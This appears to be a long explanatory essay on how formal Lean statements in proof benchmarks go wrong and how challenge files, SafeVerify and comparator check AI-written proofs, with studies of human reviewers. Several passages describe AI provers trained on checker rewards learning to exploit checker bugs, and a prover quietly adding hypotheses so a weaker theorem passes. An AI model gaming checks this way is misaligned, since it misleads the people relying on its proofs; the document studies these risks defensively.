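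Not every missing hypothesis matters, though, and it can be hard to tell. The audit's leading example is an exercise about a linear map L from one vector space, V, to another, W. The exercise supposes that V is finite-dimensional. The ProofNet version, shortened and in current syntax, is:

```
theorem exercise_3_8 [Field F] [Module F V] [Module F W]
    (L : V →ₗ[F] W) :
    ∃ U : Submodule F V,
      U ⊓ ker L = ⊥ ∧ range L = U.map L
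```

The first line makes V and W vector spaces over a field F, and the second introduces the map L. The claim on the third line is that V has a subspace U with the two properties on the last line. U shares only the zero vector with the kernel of L (the vectors that L sends to zero), and U and V have the same image under L. No assumption limits the dimension of V.

The theorem is true without the limit to finite dimensions, although the audit says it needs one. U can be found by extending a basis of the kernel to a basis of V and taking the span of the added vectors. Every v in V is then k + u, with k in the kernel and u in U, so L(v) = L(u). The extension takes finitely many steps in a finite-dimensional space. In an infinite-dimensional one it needs the axiom of choice, which is among Lean's standard axioms. The Lean statement differs from the textbook exercise, as the audit says, but only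 in being more general, and a solver has to justify one step differently. A reviewer who spots a missing hypothesis still has to look for a counterexample before calling the theorem false.

### When 2 − 3 = 0

Many false statements come from rounding in Lean's arithmetic and from junk values, the results Lean gives for operations that are normally undefined. In the natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0, and The Lean Language Reference defines division so that it drops the remainder and returns 0 when the divisor is 0. In the real numbers, 5/0 and √(−1) are also 0.

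These conventions don't make Lean inconsistent. A law that would fail at zero has a condition attached, so (a/b) · b = a requires b ≠ 0. Other laws become simpler. For example, (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c holds for every c, because both sides are 0 when c is 0. Problems arise when someone copies a formula from a textbook that uses the ordinary conventions.

One FormalMath problem claims that the set M of numbers a² + 1 lies strictly inside the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout, so b² − 4b becomes 0 whenever b is less than 4.

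| b | b² − 4b + 5, ordinary arithmetic | b² − 4b + 5, Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 17 | 17 |

In ordinary arithmetic, N is {1, 2, 5, 10, 17, …} and M is {2, 5, 10, 17, …}, so the claim is true. In Lean, N is missing 1 and 2, but M still contains 2. N therefore lies strictly inside M, the reverse of the relationship in the Lean statement.

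Division causes similar errors. Another problem asks for the smallest whole number n with 1/2 < n/9, and the answer is 5. With natural-number division, 1/2 is 0 and n/9 is 0 until n reaches 9, so the answer in Lean is 9.

Numbering can bring in a division by zero that nobody wrote. A ProofNet exercise asks for a proof that

(Σ aⱼbⱼ)² ≤ (Σ j·aⱼ²) · (Σ bⱼ²/j)

where j runs from 1 to n. Lean's usual numbering starts at 0, and the formal version followed it. Suppose there is only one term, with a and b both equal to 1. In the textbook's numbering, the inequality is 1 ≤ 1. If j is 0, the right-hand side becomes (0 · 1) · (1/0), which is 0, and the inequality is 1 ≤ 0.

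The audit found 1,518 places where a divisor might be zero and 796 where a subtraction of natural numbers might be cut off at zero. Many of these are harmless, but a reader can't tell which from the formula alone, because that also depends on the type of each number.

### Vacuous

The contradiction in the olympiad problem about an infinite word with minimal period N comes from three lines of its formal version, in which n is a positive integer:

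- `2 ^ n < N` makes N at least 3.
- `Periodic W N` means that the word W repeats after N places.
- `∀ N' < N, ¬Periodic W N'` means that no smaller number N' is a period.

Because N is at least 3, the last line also applies to N' = 0. But 0 is a period of every word, so no word can satisfy that line. Adding the condition `0 < N'` fixes the line.

A FormalMath problem fails for much the same reason. It concerns a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … in which, for every positive n, the terms a_d whose index d divides n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to show that n always divides aₙ. The Lean version leaves out "positive", so the condition must also hold for n = 0. Lean defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis therefore requires 0 = 1, and no sequence satisfies it.

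In both cases somebody left out a restriction within a hypothesis, which made the hypothesis too strong for anything to satisfy. In a third example, the error was at the upper end of the index range. The original problem has increasing numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ and adds the convention that aₙ₊₁ means a₁, which makes a cyclic formula easier to write. The Lean version required the whole list, including the extra term, to increase, and also required the extra term to equal the first. A reviewer who tried to write down one example that met the hypotheses would have got stuck in all three cases.

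### About something else

Some formal statements, true or false, address a different question from the intended one. A ProverBench problem with three separate faults says that the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy satisfy x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x.

The first fault is in the original problem. Substituting y = u + 2x turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, whose solutions have the form u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, but the problem prints this as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. For example, x = 1 and y = 4 solve the equation and give u = 2. Then u + x√3 is 2 + √3, while x + u√3 is 1 + 2√3, which is not a power of 2 + √3.

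The Lean version copies that mistake and omits the condition u = y − 2x, so u can be any integer. It also introduces n at the start of the theorem, which means "for every n" where the problem needs "for some n". Even with u and x in the right places, the theorem would mean that each solution equals every power of 2 + √3. A reviewer could have found the last two faults by comparing the Lean with the printed problem, but would have needed to check the mathematics to find the first.

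A definition can also describe something other than what its name suggests. In *What lean can't do*, Young (2022) asked on a Lean forum whether the system guarantees that a proved statement is correct. The programmer Mario Carneiro replied that Lean can't stop anyone from defining the rational numbers and calling them the real numbers. He thought this was very unlikely in Mathlib, because people curate it.

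A misspelled name can have a similar effect. Lean has a feature that treats some undeclared names as new, arbitrary objects, so people don't have to declare each one. If an AI translator misspells a name, Lean may add a new object to the theorem, and the file still compiles. The audit warns that people often notice the mistake only when they try to prove the statement and find it trivial or impossible.

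### What happened to the scores

To measure how the faults affected test results, the auditors corrected by hand 20 problems that had certified faults and were unprovable as written. Two small provers from 2025 had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. The faulty problems had been lowering the scores because an impossible problem is scored as a failure.

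Correcting statements that were too easy lowered the scores. The provers that the auditors tested solved a smaller share of the problems in ProofNet#, a human-corrected edition of ProofNet, than in the original. Faults that make problems impossible lower a score, while faults that make them trivial raise it, so the two can cancel out. If a benchmark has three impossible problems that a prover could have solved in their intended form, and three trivial ones that it could not have, the prover's score is the same as it would be on a correct benchmark. Twenty problems and two small models are too few to estimate the net effect on any leaderboard, but they show that a plausible total score is no evidence that the individual statements are right.

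### Why a false axiom is worse than a false hypothesis

Suppose someone needs an unproved claim P to prove a result C. If they state P as a hypothesis, their theorem is "if P, then C". If P is false, the theorem is still true but useless, because anyone who wants to get C from it must first prove P, which is impossible. If they add P as an axiom instead, their theorem is just C. Others can then use it without proving P, and C may be false if P is.

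In the discussion that Young started, Yakov Pechersky paired the theorem that assumes 1 = 2 with a second example, in which a lemma states that 1 = 2 but leaves its proof unfinished, and a theorem uses the lemma to conclude that 3 = 4. The theorem's statement is just "3 = 4", with no hypothesis to alert a reader, and the unfinished proof appears only in Lean's list of axioms. A reviewer therefore has to check both the statement for hypotheses and the list for axioms.

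A theorem can also rest on an axiom in a file that its readers have never opened. In Lean's editor, a double check mark next to a proved theorem means, as The Lean Language Reference explains, that the theorem follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the current file and its imports. Lean's list of the axioms a proof uses would still include the imported axiom. Lean's manual describes how to compare that list automatically with an expected one, so that an update to somebody else's library can't bring in a new axiom unnoticed. A false axiom that the proof doesn't use won't appear on the list and doesn't affect the proof.

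Even a true axiom can undermine a test of a prover. The audit gives the example of an axiom that −a/(1 + a) is greater than −1 whenever a is greater than −1. This is true because the fraction equals 1/(1 + a) − 1 and 1/(1 + a) is positive, but a prover can cite the axiom instead of doing the algebra. Benchmark problems that end in Lean's `sorry` placeholder carry the same risk, because Lean makes the unproved statement available to later proofs.

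Some extra axioms are claims about software rather than mathematics. The command `native_decide` settles a question by running compiled code, and the proof then depends on an axiom that the compiled answer is right. The reader has to trust the whole compiler as well as the kernel, and compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements.

### Gödel's missing clause

A short list of axioms can contain a contradiction that experts miss for decades. In 1970 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote a one-page argument for the existence of God. *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* (Benzmüller and Scott, 2025) recounts that Gödel showed a sketch of it in confidence to Dana Scott, a fellow logician. Scott presented a slightly altered version in a seminar without permission, and the argument soon attracted many commentaries.

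The argument takes the idea of a "positive" property as basic and uses "necessarily" to mean "in every possible world". Three of its axioms matter here:

- Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
- Any property that a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
- Necessary existence is positive.

Necessary existence depends on another term, "essence". In Gödel's manuscript, a property φ is an essence of x if φ necessarily implies every property that x has. And x has necessary existence if, for each essence of x, there is necessarily something that has it. The definition of essence doesn't require x to have the property φ, and a contradiction follows from that gap:

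1. Take a property that nothing can have, such as being different from oneself. It implies every property, for the same reason that anything is true of all the unicorns in an empty room. By Gödel's definition, it is therefore an essence of everything.
2. If x had necessary existence, something would have to have this empty property. Nothing can, so nothing has necessary existence.
3. Necessary existence is thus an empty property too, and it also implies every property. Since it is positive, every property is positive.
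4. But a property and its negation can't both be positive.

The automated prover Leo-II found the contradiction in Gödel's ontological argument in 2013. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel’s Ontological Argument* that nobody had noticed it since the manuscript appeared in the early 1970s. They then took a long time to understand the prover's output, and had to reconstruct the refutation in the proof assistant Isabelle.

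Scott's version never had this problem, because its definition of essence adds the condition that x has the property φ, which blocks the first step. Scott added the condition because it seemed natural, without knowing that it prevented a contradiction. Benzmüller, Weber and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *Computer-Assisted Analysis of the Anderson-Hájek Ontological Controversy*, call his reason for adding it cosmetic.

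The human readers did slightly better than this suggests. The philosopher Robert Adams had noticed that an impossible property would count as an essence of everything, and that unwelcome conclusions followed, but he did not identify the inconsistency. Some of Gödel's earlier notes contain the clause missing in 1970, so he may have left it out by accident. The version that spread from Scott's seminar was consistent, so some people who studied the argument were not reading the faulty text.

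A program that searches for models showed that the repaired axioms are consistent by finding a model with a single possible world and a single God-like being. That did not settle whether the axioms were acceptable. The repaired argument also implies that everything true is necessarily true, so nothing could have been otherwise. Benzmüller and colleagues report that this drew strong criticism and led several philosophers to revise the axioms. Benzmüller and Scott think it reasonable to assume that Gödel wanted this consequence.

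## Fixing the assumptions before the prover starts

A reviewer can look for faults like these before an AI system starts on the proof, when adding a missing condition takes one line of Lean. After the search, the same change can reveal that the finished proof is of the wrong theorem, and the people who paid for it have a reason to hope that nobody checks the assumptions.

The usual tool for this is a challenge file, a short trusted file with the formal statement and the definitions it needs, but no proof. Here is one for Goldbach's conjecture:

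```
import Mathlib

theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h4 : 4 ≤ n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n := by
  sorry
```

The placeholder `sorry` marks the place where the proof will go. The procedure then has five steps:

1. A person writes the challenge file, or reads and approves a draft by someone else (possibly an AI). For Goldbach, this includes checking that the conditions cover every even number from 4 up, and trying a case or two by hand.
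2. The person lists the axioms that the proof may use, normally Lean's three standard ones.
3. The person freezes the file by keeping a copy where the prover can't change it.
4. The AI system searches for a proof. It can write as many lemmas, definitions and files as it likes, provided that the finished work contains a theorem with the same name and statement.
5. A separate tool compares the finished work with the challenge file, checks the axioms and runs the proof through the kernel.

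Freezing has to include the versions of Lean and Mathlib, because a library update can change what an untouched statement means. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's public collection of 7,559 formal statements, gives this as a reason for publishing numbered snapshots. If the prover finds that the statement is false, the person corrects the file and the review starts again, because a quick fix can introduce a new fault as easily as the first draft did.

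Karazoupis's altered version of Goldbach's conjecture, which any prover can prove in one line, shows how much depends on the statement the reviewer approves at the start. The comparison would have accepted a proof of the altered version if the reviewer had approved that version, but would have rejected it if the reviewer had fixed the correct statement beforehand, because p + q − n = 0 is a different formula from p + q = n.

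Rute (2025) argues in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* that challenge files are useful even to people who never run the comparison, because they give everyone the same target. Rute would allow an extra axiom in some cases, for instance to stand in for an important earlier result that is too hard to verify in Lean, but he estimates that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

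### What the axiom list, SafeVerify and comparator check

Lean's `#print axioms` command finds unfinished proofs and extra axioms anywhere beneath a theorem, but it doesn't check whether the theorem is the intended one. It also runs in the same Lean session as the code being checked, which matters because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean compiles it. In September 2023, the Lean user Jannis Limperg used such a program to prove a falsehood without anything unusual appearing in the axiom list. The discussion around his example seems to have led to lean4checker, a tool that rechecks the stored proofs with the kernel after compilation.

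SafeVerify, by a programmer who goes by GasStationManager, adds the comparison between two compiled files, a target and a submission. According to the project's page, every theorem and definition in the target must reappear in the submission with the same name and type, and finished definitions must have the same content. The tool also reruns the submission through the kernel and rejects any axiom beyond the standard three.

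SafeVerify doesn't rerun the files that a submission imports, so an AI-written project spread over many files needs lean4checker as well. It also lets a submission change any definition that depends on an unfinished one. If a finished function g calls an unfinished function f, the prover can rewrite g along with f, which the person who wrote the target might not expect.

The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, built comparator for a series of AI mathematics competitions. Comparator's main developer, Henrik Böving, explains the design in *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025), a forum discussion. The user trusts the challenge file and assumes the solution may be "arbitrarily evil". Comparator compiles the solution in a sandbox, which keeps the code from reaching the rest of the computer, and exports the result to an inert format. It then compares the two files' versions of every definition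 the statement uses, directly or indirectly. Finally, it checks the axioms and runs everything, including Mathlib, through the kernel.

| | Axiom list | SafeVerify | comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds extra axioms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compares the statement with a trusted file | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reruns the proof through the kernel | No | Yes, without imports | Yes, with imports |
| Seals off the AI's code during compilation | No | No | Yes |

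In October 2025, the comparison took 176 lines of code, and most of the remaining code was there as a precaution. Checking one AI-assisted proof of an Erdős problem took about 20 seconds on a single processor core. That is fast enough for a final check but too slow for training an AI system, which may need thousands of attempts checked.

Comparator requires the solution to state the same formula as the challenge, not just an equivalent one. If a challenge file for Fermat's Last Theorem has `n > 2`, a solution with `n ≥ 3` won't match, though the two conditions are equivalent for whole numbers. The prover can fix this by adding a final theorem stated exactly as in the challenge. The strictness is somewhat inconvenient, but it means the tool never has to determine whether two differently worded statements are equivalent.

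### Three guarantees and six conditions

If comparator accepts a solution, its documentation, *Comparator*, guarantees three things about each theorem that the user named. The theorem proves the same statement as the challenge file, it uses no axioms outside the permitted list, and the Lean kernel accepts it. The guarantees depend on six conditions:

- The challenge file, everything it imports and the project's build settings are trustworthy.
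- Nobody has already compiled the solution, or any other potentially hostile file, in the same place. Doing so could have altered the challenge file.
- The sandbox program and the export program are both installed.
- The sandbox works, and the solution doesn't break out of it.
- The kernel is correct. A user who also runs the independent checker nanoda needs only one of the two to be correct.
- The user isn't running comparator with administrator rights.

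Most of these conditions concern computer security, and some have become easier to meet. For example, de Moura explains that since version 4.35, Lean has had a command that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. Only the condition about the challenge file requires mathematical judgement. It covers more than the few lines on the screen, because "everything it imports" includes the definitions in Mathlib.

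Comparator's rule against compiling the solution before the check put off some of its intended users. In *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025), Boris Alexeev, a mathematician who works on Erdős problems with AI, pointed out that he compiles half-finished solutions for a long time before he has a proof. Rute replied that Alexeev could keep doing this as long as he kept the challenge file somewhere safe, such as a public repository, and ran the final check on a fresh machine. The rule guards against code that tampers with the challenge file, but Rute thought the AI systems of the time could not write such code.

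By the end of 2025, neither Alexeev nor the developers of the AI prover Seed-Prover had used comparator. In September 2026, FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* announced a proof that had passed comparator, as had Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Comparator can't give its full guarantee when the prover must find an answer as well as prove it correct, because the challenge file then has to leave a definition blank. For example, a challenge file might pose the question of whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by leaving a proposition called `ChallengeSolution` blank and requiring a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a prover can fill the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one line. Comparator would accept this, since the name and type match, the axioms are permitted and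 the proof is valid. The documentation therefore requires a person or another program to check what the prover put in the blank.

### Why unreviewed AI proofs count as malicious

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones. An honest attempt is meant to produce a valid proof, even if it contains many mistakes. Malicious code is written to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the computer, and the manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category.

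An AI prover doesn't need the bad intentions that the word suggests. Developers often train provers by rewarding them whenever a checker accepts a proof. If the checker has a weakness, this training rewards exploiting it as much as doing the mathematics. Rute worried that developers who rely on a weak checker during training would unknowingly teach their models to exploit Lean. Something similar had already happened with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the `apply?` bug.

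In Rute's discussion of standards, Timothy Chow distinguished several kinds of adversary, including a government with almost unlimited resources and a person who refuses to admit a mistake. He described an AI model as good at smooth talking and at finding subtle bugs, though not intentionally malicious. He thought nobody could defend against every adversary, so people should state which ones they have in mind.

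Unprompted attacks by AI provers seem to be rare, going by Breitner's experience. But a reader has no practical way to tell whether a million-line proof is an honest attempt or a malicious one, and running comparator, as the manual advises, takes little effort by comparison.

### Review before the search and review afterwards

Someone who reviews a statement before the proof search starts doesn't know which version of it will turn out to be provable, so it is hard for them to adjust it to fit the proof, even by accident. A prover that writes its own definitions may write ones that make the proof easier. Early review also avoids using a lot of computing time on the wrong theorem.

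The drawback is that nobody has yet tested the statement by trying to prove it. *Formal Conjectures* calls it "notoriously difficult" to formalize a problem correctly without also giving a formal proof. Freezing the statement then preserves any mistakes the reviewers missed. After the release of one frozen set of 100 problems, its maintainers found that at least 14 statements didn't match their sources. Four of them were unprovable as written and three were weaker than intended. The maintainers leave such mistakes in the frozen set so that test scores stay comparable, and correct them in the next one.

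A finished proof can also show that a hypothesis in the statement is unnecessary. The first version of Erdős problem 124 in *Formal Conjectures* included an extra hypothesis by mistake. Alexeev used Aristotle, an AI prover, to prove that version, and the proof did not use the extra hypothesis, so the theorem holds without it. Nobody could have known before the search that this mistake would be harmless. The result was still weaker than Erdős had meant, for a different reason. In addition to the review before publication, the maintainers now have a person recheck the statement whenever someone proves one of their open conjectures.

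Many proofs never had a challenge file in the first place. A research project may find out what it can prove only by proving it. In September 2025, after an AI system called Gauss had produced a large Lean proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem, Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, proposed a procedure for these cases:

1. Trace the main theorem back through all the definitions it uses.
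2. Generate a template that contains only that theorem and those definitions, with the proofs left out.
3. Have a person inspect the template.
4. Rerun the whole project through the kernel with lean4checker.
5. Compare the template with the finished project, using SafeVerify or a similar tool.

The template for Gauss's theorem would have been short, because the statement used only one definition from outside Mathlib. The procedure is almost the same as with a challenge file, except that the file comes from the work it is supposed to test.

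### When the challenge file comes from the AI's own output

Suppose somebody asks an AI system to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and the system adds the hypothesis that n is a multiple of 4, a case that Fermat himself could prove. A program then extracts a challenge file from the finished work and copies the extra hypothesis into it. The two statements are therefore identical, and Comparator accepts the proof.

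When Rute suggested extracting the challenge file automatically from AI output, Böving called this "an easy trap". Comparator relies on the challenge file being trustworthy, and a copy of the AI's statement is no more trustworthy than the original.

Rute's answer was that an extracted file is still worth having because a person can read it. An odd condition about multiples of 4 would strike almost any mathematician as wrong in three lines of Lean, but could go unnoticed among 13 million. The match also has some value because it confirms that the long proof establishes what the short file states, but it can't replace reading the file. "Comparator accepted it" therefore means much less when nobody has read the extracted file than when a person wrote the file beforehand.

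This answer works less well if the statement depends on long definitions that the AI also wrote. One example is the AI company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry. Buzzard wrote on the Xena blog that he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the proof's definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that fit into no family. He wrote that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

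A valid proof is some evidence that the definitions are right. If the theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list, a definition that misdescribed a sporadic group would normally leave the real one off and make the theorem false, so a valid proof makes that kind of mistake unlikely. But it gives no protection against a definition that is too broad, because adding groups to the list only makes the theorem easier to prove.

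If the theorem is easy to state, somebody who hasn't looked at the AI's version can break the circle by writing a new statement, which the prover then has to derive from the theorem it already has. In the Fermat example, the new statement would cover every n greater than 2, and a theorem about multiples of 4 wouldn't be enough to prove it. Rute suggested this in the same discussion, and volunteers later did much the same when they checked the Riemann proof against a separately written file.

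### Three results and the statements that came before them

Three major results of 2026 show how early review can help. In each case, the Lean proof was of a formal statement of the problem that was already in *Formal Conjectures* and that people had reviewed before publication.

One was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, announced in July. Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the conjecture concerns polynomial maps from n complex numbers to n complex numbers. The Jacobian of such a map is the determinant of its matrix of derivatives. According to the conjecture, if the Jacobian is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse. The counterexample shows that this fails for n ≥ 3.

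With a disproof, the danger is a formal statement that claims too much, since it may have trivial counterexamples. Suppose the formal version had allowed any number system instead of the complex numbers. In arithmetic modulo 2, the polynomial x − x² has derivative 1 − 2x, which equals 1, yet it sends both 0 and 1 to 0 and so has no inverse. A prover could have refuted that version in one line without settling the question for the complex numbers. Because the statement was public before the counterexample, nobody could have broadened it to fit one.

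The Hopf problem is whether the six-dimensional sphere can have a complex structure, roughly a system of coordinates in complex numbers that fit together smoothly. Bischoff and Howlett describe how an AI answered it in *AI solves 79-year-old math mystery of six-dimensional spheres*. Levent Alpöge wrote up the result that the sphere does have such a structure, and Alexeev published a formal proof in *HopfProblem* under the username plby. Alexeev's summary specifies a complex structure "compatible with its standard topology". Without that condition, the theorem would be trivial, because one could pair off the points of the sphere with those of three-dimensional complex space and copy the coordinates across.

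The third result was about the Navier–Stokes equations. According to Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, OpenAI announced it on 8 September with a Lean proof. Proving any one of four statements, A to D, settles the official prize problem. Under A and B, smooth solutions always exist when no outside force acts on the fluid. Under C and D, there is some starting flow and some smooth force for which no smooth solution exists for all time. OpenAI proved C and D. Its formal statement comes from *Formal Conjectures*, with changes only to imports, labels and notation.

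The formal statement has to include the force, which a headline about "Navier–Stokes blow-up" leaves out. Blow-up without force is a separate result, which Tao reported in November. OpenAI's written argument also differs from the Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues, who found the differences, treat proving a statement already in Lean as much easier than faithfully translating a whole paper.

All three problems are famous, and experts had discussed their wording for decades. Chow thought it much harder to check that a Lean theorem matches a lemma in a preprint, where no earlier statement exists. OpenAI published challenge files for comparator in its October release, but only together with the results. For the paper on Lech's conjecture, comparator can confirm that the code proves the corollary stated in the challenge file, but a reader still has to open the paper to find out that the main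 theorem is missing from the file.

### A protocol with the human check at the end

In 2025, a team working with GPT-5 left the human check until last. One instance of the model wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language, and others looked for flaws in it for up to 15 rounds. The proof was then translated into Lean, and a person compared the premises and conclusion of the Lean code with those of the original theorem. The system solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It also proved or refuted 20 of 66 published conjectures about cyclic numbers, which are related to the primes.

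The conjectures had a fixed English wording but no fixed Lean version, which left some questions open until the end. One refutation was formally correct but relied on just one of finitely many exceptions, which wouldn't satisfy a mathematician who wanted to know about large numbers. Some of the proofs covered only sufficiently large numbers. Anyone writing a challenge file would have had to choose between "all numbers" and "all sufficiently large numbers" before the search began.

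The team also had no fixed list of axioms. To save labour, it at first let the AI treat any step it could find on the web as an axiom, so Lean checked only the remaining steps. Experts later found mistakes in some of the proofs. Mathematicians normally rely on known results, but with a list of permitted axioms, someone would have had to approve each result the AI assumed.

The final step also took a lot of work, because GPT-5 was bad at translating its own proofs into Lean and a person had to write much of the code. AI systems have since taken over most of that work. A reviewer at the end of such a process now reads a statement that an AI wrote, so it is more important to have an independent statement to compare it with.

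### Rerunning the axiom list as a test

The automatic comparison of axiom lists that Lean's manual describes can cover a whole project. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, records the expected axioms for all 56 of its declarations. Every rebuild compares the actual axioms with this record and fails if they differ.

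Such differences occur even when nobody edits the proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a one-line theorem about even numbers that depends on two of the three standard axioms under Lean 4.35 and on all three under Lean 4.36, because the newer release finds a different proof of a small fact the theorem needs. The change is harmless, and comparator's usual settings would allow it because they permit all three axioms. An exact record still shows the change, so a person can decide whether it matters.

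The theorem in the game theory paper also depends on an assumption that no axiom list would show. It concerns stag hunts, games in which everyone does best by cooperating but a player who cooperates alone does badly. If the players announce their choices through a verified mechanism, announcing "cooperate" is never worse for a player than the alternative. This holds only if the announcements match the players' intentions, which Lean can't prove about real players.

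The paper makes this premise an explicit condition called `TrustedOracle`. It gives an example that meets the condition, which shows that the condition isn't contradictory and so the theorem isn't vacuous. It also gives an example that fails the condition. Because the condition doesn't hold automatically, anyone who applies the theorem to real players has to give a reason to believe their announcements.

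## How well people judge formal statements

A challenge file offers no protection if the person who approves it has misread it. Few researchers have measured how often that happens, and most of them work on robots and software. Their experiments give a rough idea of how often readers err and in which direction.

### Checking the rules of a game

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) is the most direct test. It had 62 people check rules for a simulated robot playing capture the flag on a grid. To win, the robot had to bring a flag home while avoiding opponents, who stood still. Participants saw a starting position and a rule, and judged whether every route that obeyed the rule would win.

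The rules were in signal temporal logic, a language for describing how things change over time. In this logic, G with a time range means "at every moment in the range", and F means "at some moment in the range". Here is a made-up rule of the same kind:

```
G[0,30](safe) ∧ F[0,15](at flag) ∧ F[0,30](at home)
```

The robot has to be safe at every step from 0 to 30, at the flag at some step up to 15, and at home at some step up to 30. A robot that starts at home can satisfy this rule without winning, though the rule looks right. It meets the last condition at step 0, so it can walk to the flag and stay there. Requiring it to be at home at some step from 16 to 30 instead fixes the rule.

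Each participant judged 30 rules, drawn at random from 60, and chose one of three answers for each: the rule is valid, no route can satisfy it, or a losing route can satisfy it. A rule that no route can satisfy resembles a vacuous theorem, while one that allows a loss resembles a theorem that is too weak, because the machine can satisfy it without doing what the person wanted.

Participants scored 45% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking among the three answers at random would average 33%, but answering "valid" every time would average 50%, because half of the 60 rules were valid.

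Participants tended to approve the rules. They were right more often than wrong about valid rules, but the reverse was true for rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one way to win and stopped once they found it. Unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain the errors, because participants did not score significantly better when the rules were in English, though they preferred English.

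Participants were also about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Thirteen of the 62 rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, the field that uses mathematical logic to specify and verify systems. Greater familiarity was only weakly associated with higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.28). Those 13 were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong.

In a follow-up, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), the same laboratory tried making people show their work. Its title calls the logic "still tricky", after the 2023 paper's "surprisingly tricky". The 55 participants played a simpler game with two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Some had to draw routes before answering, either three winning routes to approve a rule or one losing route to reject it. Some of this group also got feedback on whether their routes obeyed the rule.

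| Group | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in score are not statistically significant, though drawing took about twice as long. The bias towards approval did not clearly recur, since people did about as well on bad rules as on good ones. This is a reason for caution about the 2023 result, or at least about how general it is.

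Drawing routes may have helped so little because a bad rule usually allows some winning routes too. Someone who reads the rule correctly and draws three winning routes may still judge the rule wrongly. One participant took a better approach, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and looking for a way to get it caught. A reviewer of a Lean statement can similarly look for the easiest way to satisfy it, which would have exposed the altered Goldbach conjecture.

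### Misreading "until" and "always"

To judge a statement, a reader first has to know what its words mean. A mistake in a talk on robot planning led a group of computer scientists to study this in a series of studies. The speaker was introducing linear temporal logic, a relative of the logic in the capture-the-flag game, and neither the speaker nor the audience, who knew something about the subject, noticed the mistake.

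In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. In a later study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues surveyed people at a research symposium on a version of the logic for sequences that end. The table gives the share of wrong answers. The questions varied between groups, so small differences mean little.

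| Group | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing one |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |
| 24 symposium respondents, 2023 | 20% | 34% |

Many of the mistakes followed a pattern. In this logic, "red until green" means the green light eventually comes on and the red light stays on until then. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 thought green might never come on. Others thought red had to go off when green came on. People also tended to read "always" into formulas that lacked it. The formula "if red is on, it is on three steps later" applies only to the first moment, but some readers took it to apply to every moment.

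Rereading doesn't correct a mistake like that, because the reader makes it again each time. The same would be true of somebody who reads a Lean statement without knowing that subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero.

Every group in the table made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them, which favours having an AI system draft the challenge file and a person check it. But a person checking somebody else's draft may be tempted to approve it.

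### Right statements and wrong ones

The closest experiment to reviewing an AI's formal statements is about software. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with a description of what it does and an AI-written assertion, and judged whether the assertion was correct. An assertion is a line of code stating something that should be true, in this case of the function's result.

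The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about as many as guessing would. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both kinds. The researchers found no evidence that experience with programming, Python or assertions improved accuracy.

The widest gap was for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect assertion omitted the step that removes repeats from the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1]. Only 10% of participants who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct one approved it.

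That "correct" assertion requires everything in the result to be in both lists, in order and without repeats, so an empty result always passes, even when the lists share elements. Kaufman and Murali counted an assertion as correct if it never rejected a right answer, even if it accepted many wrong ones.

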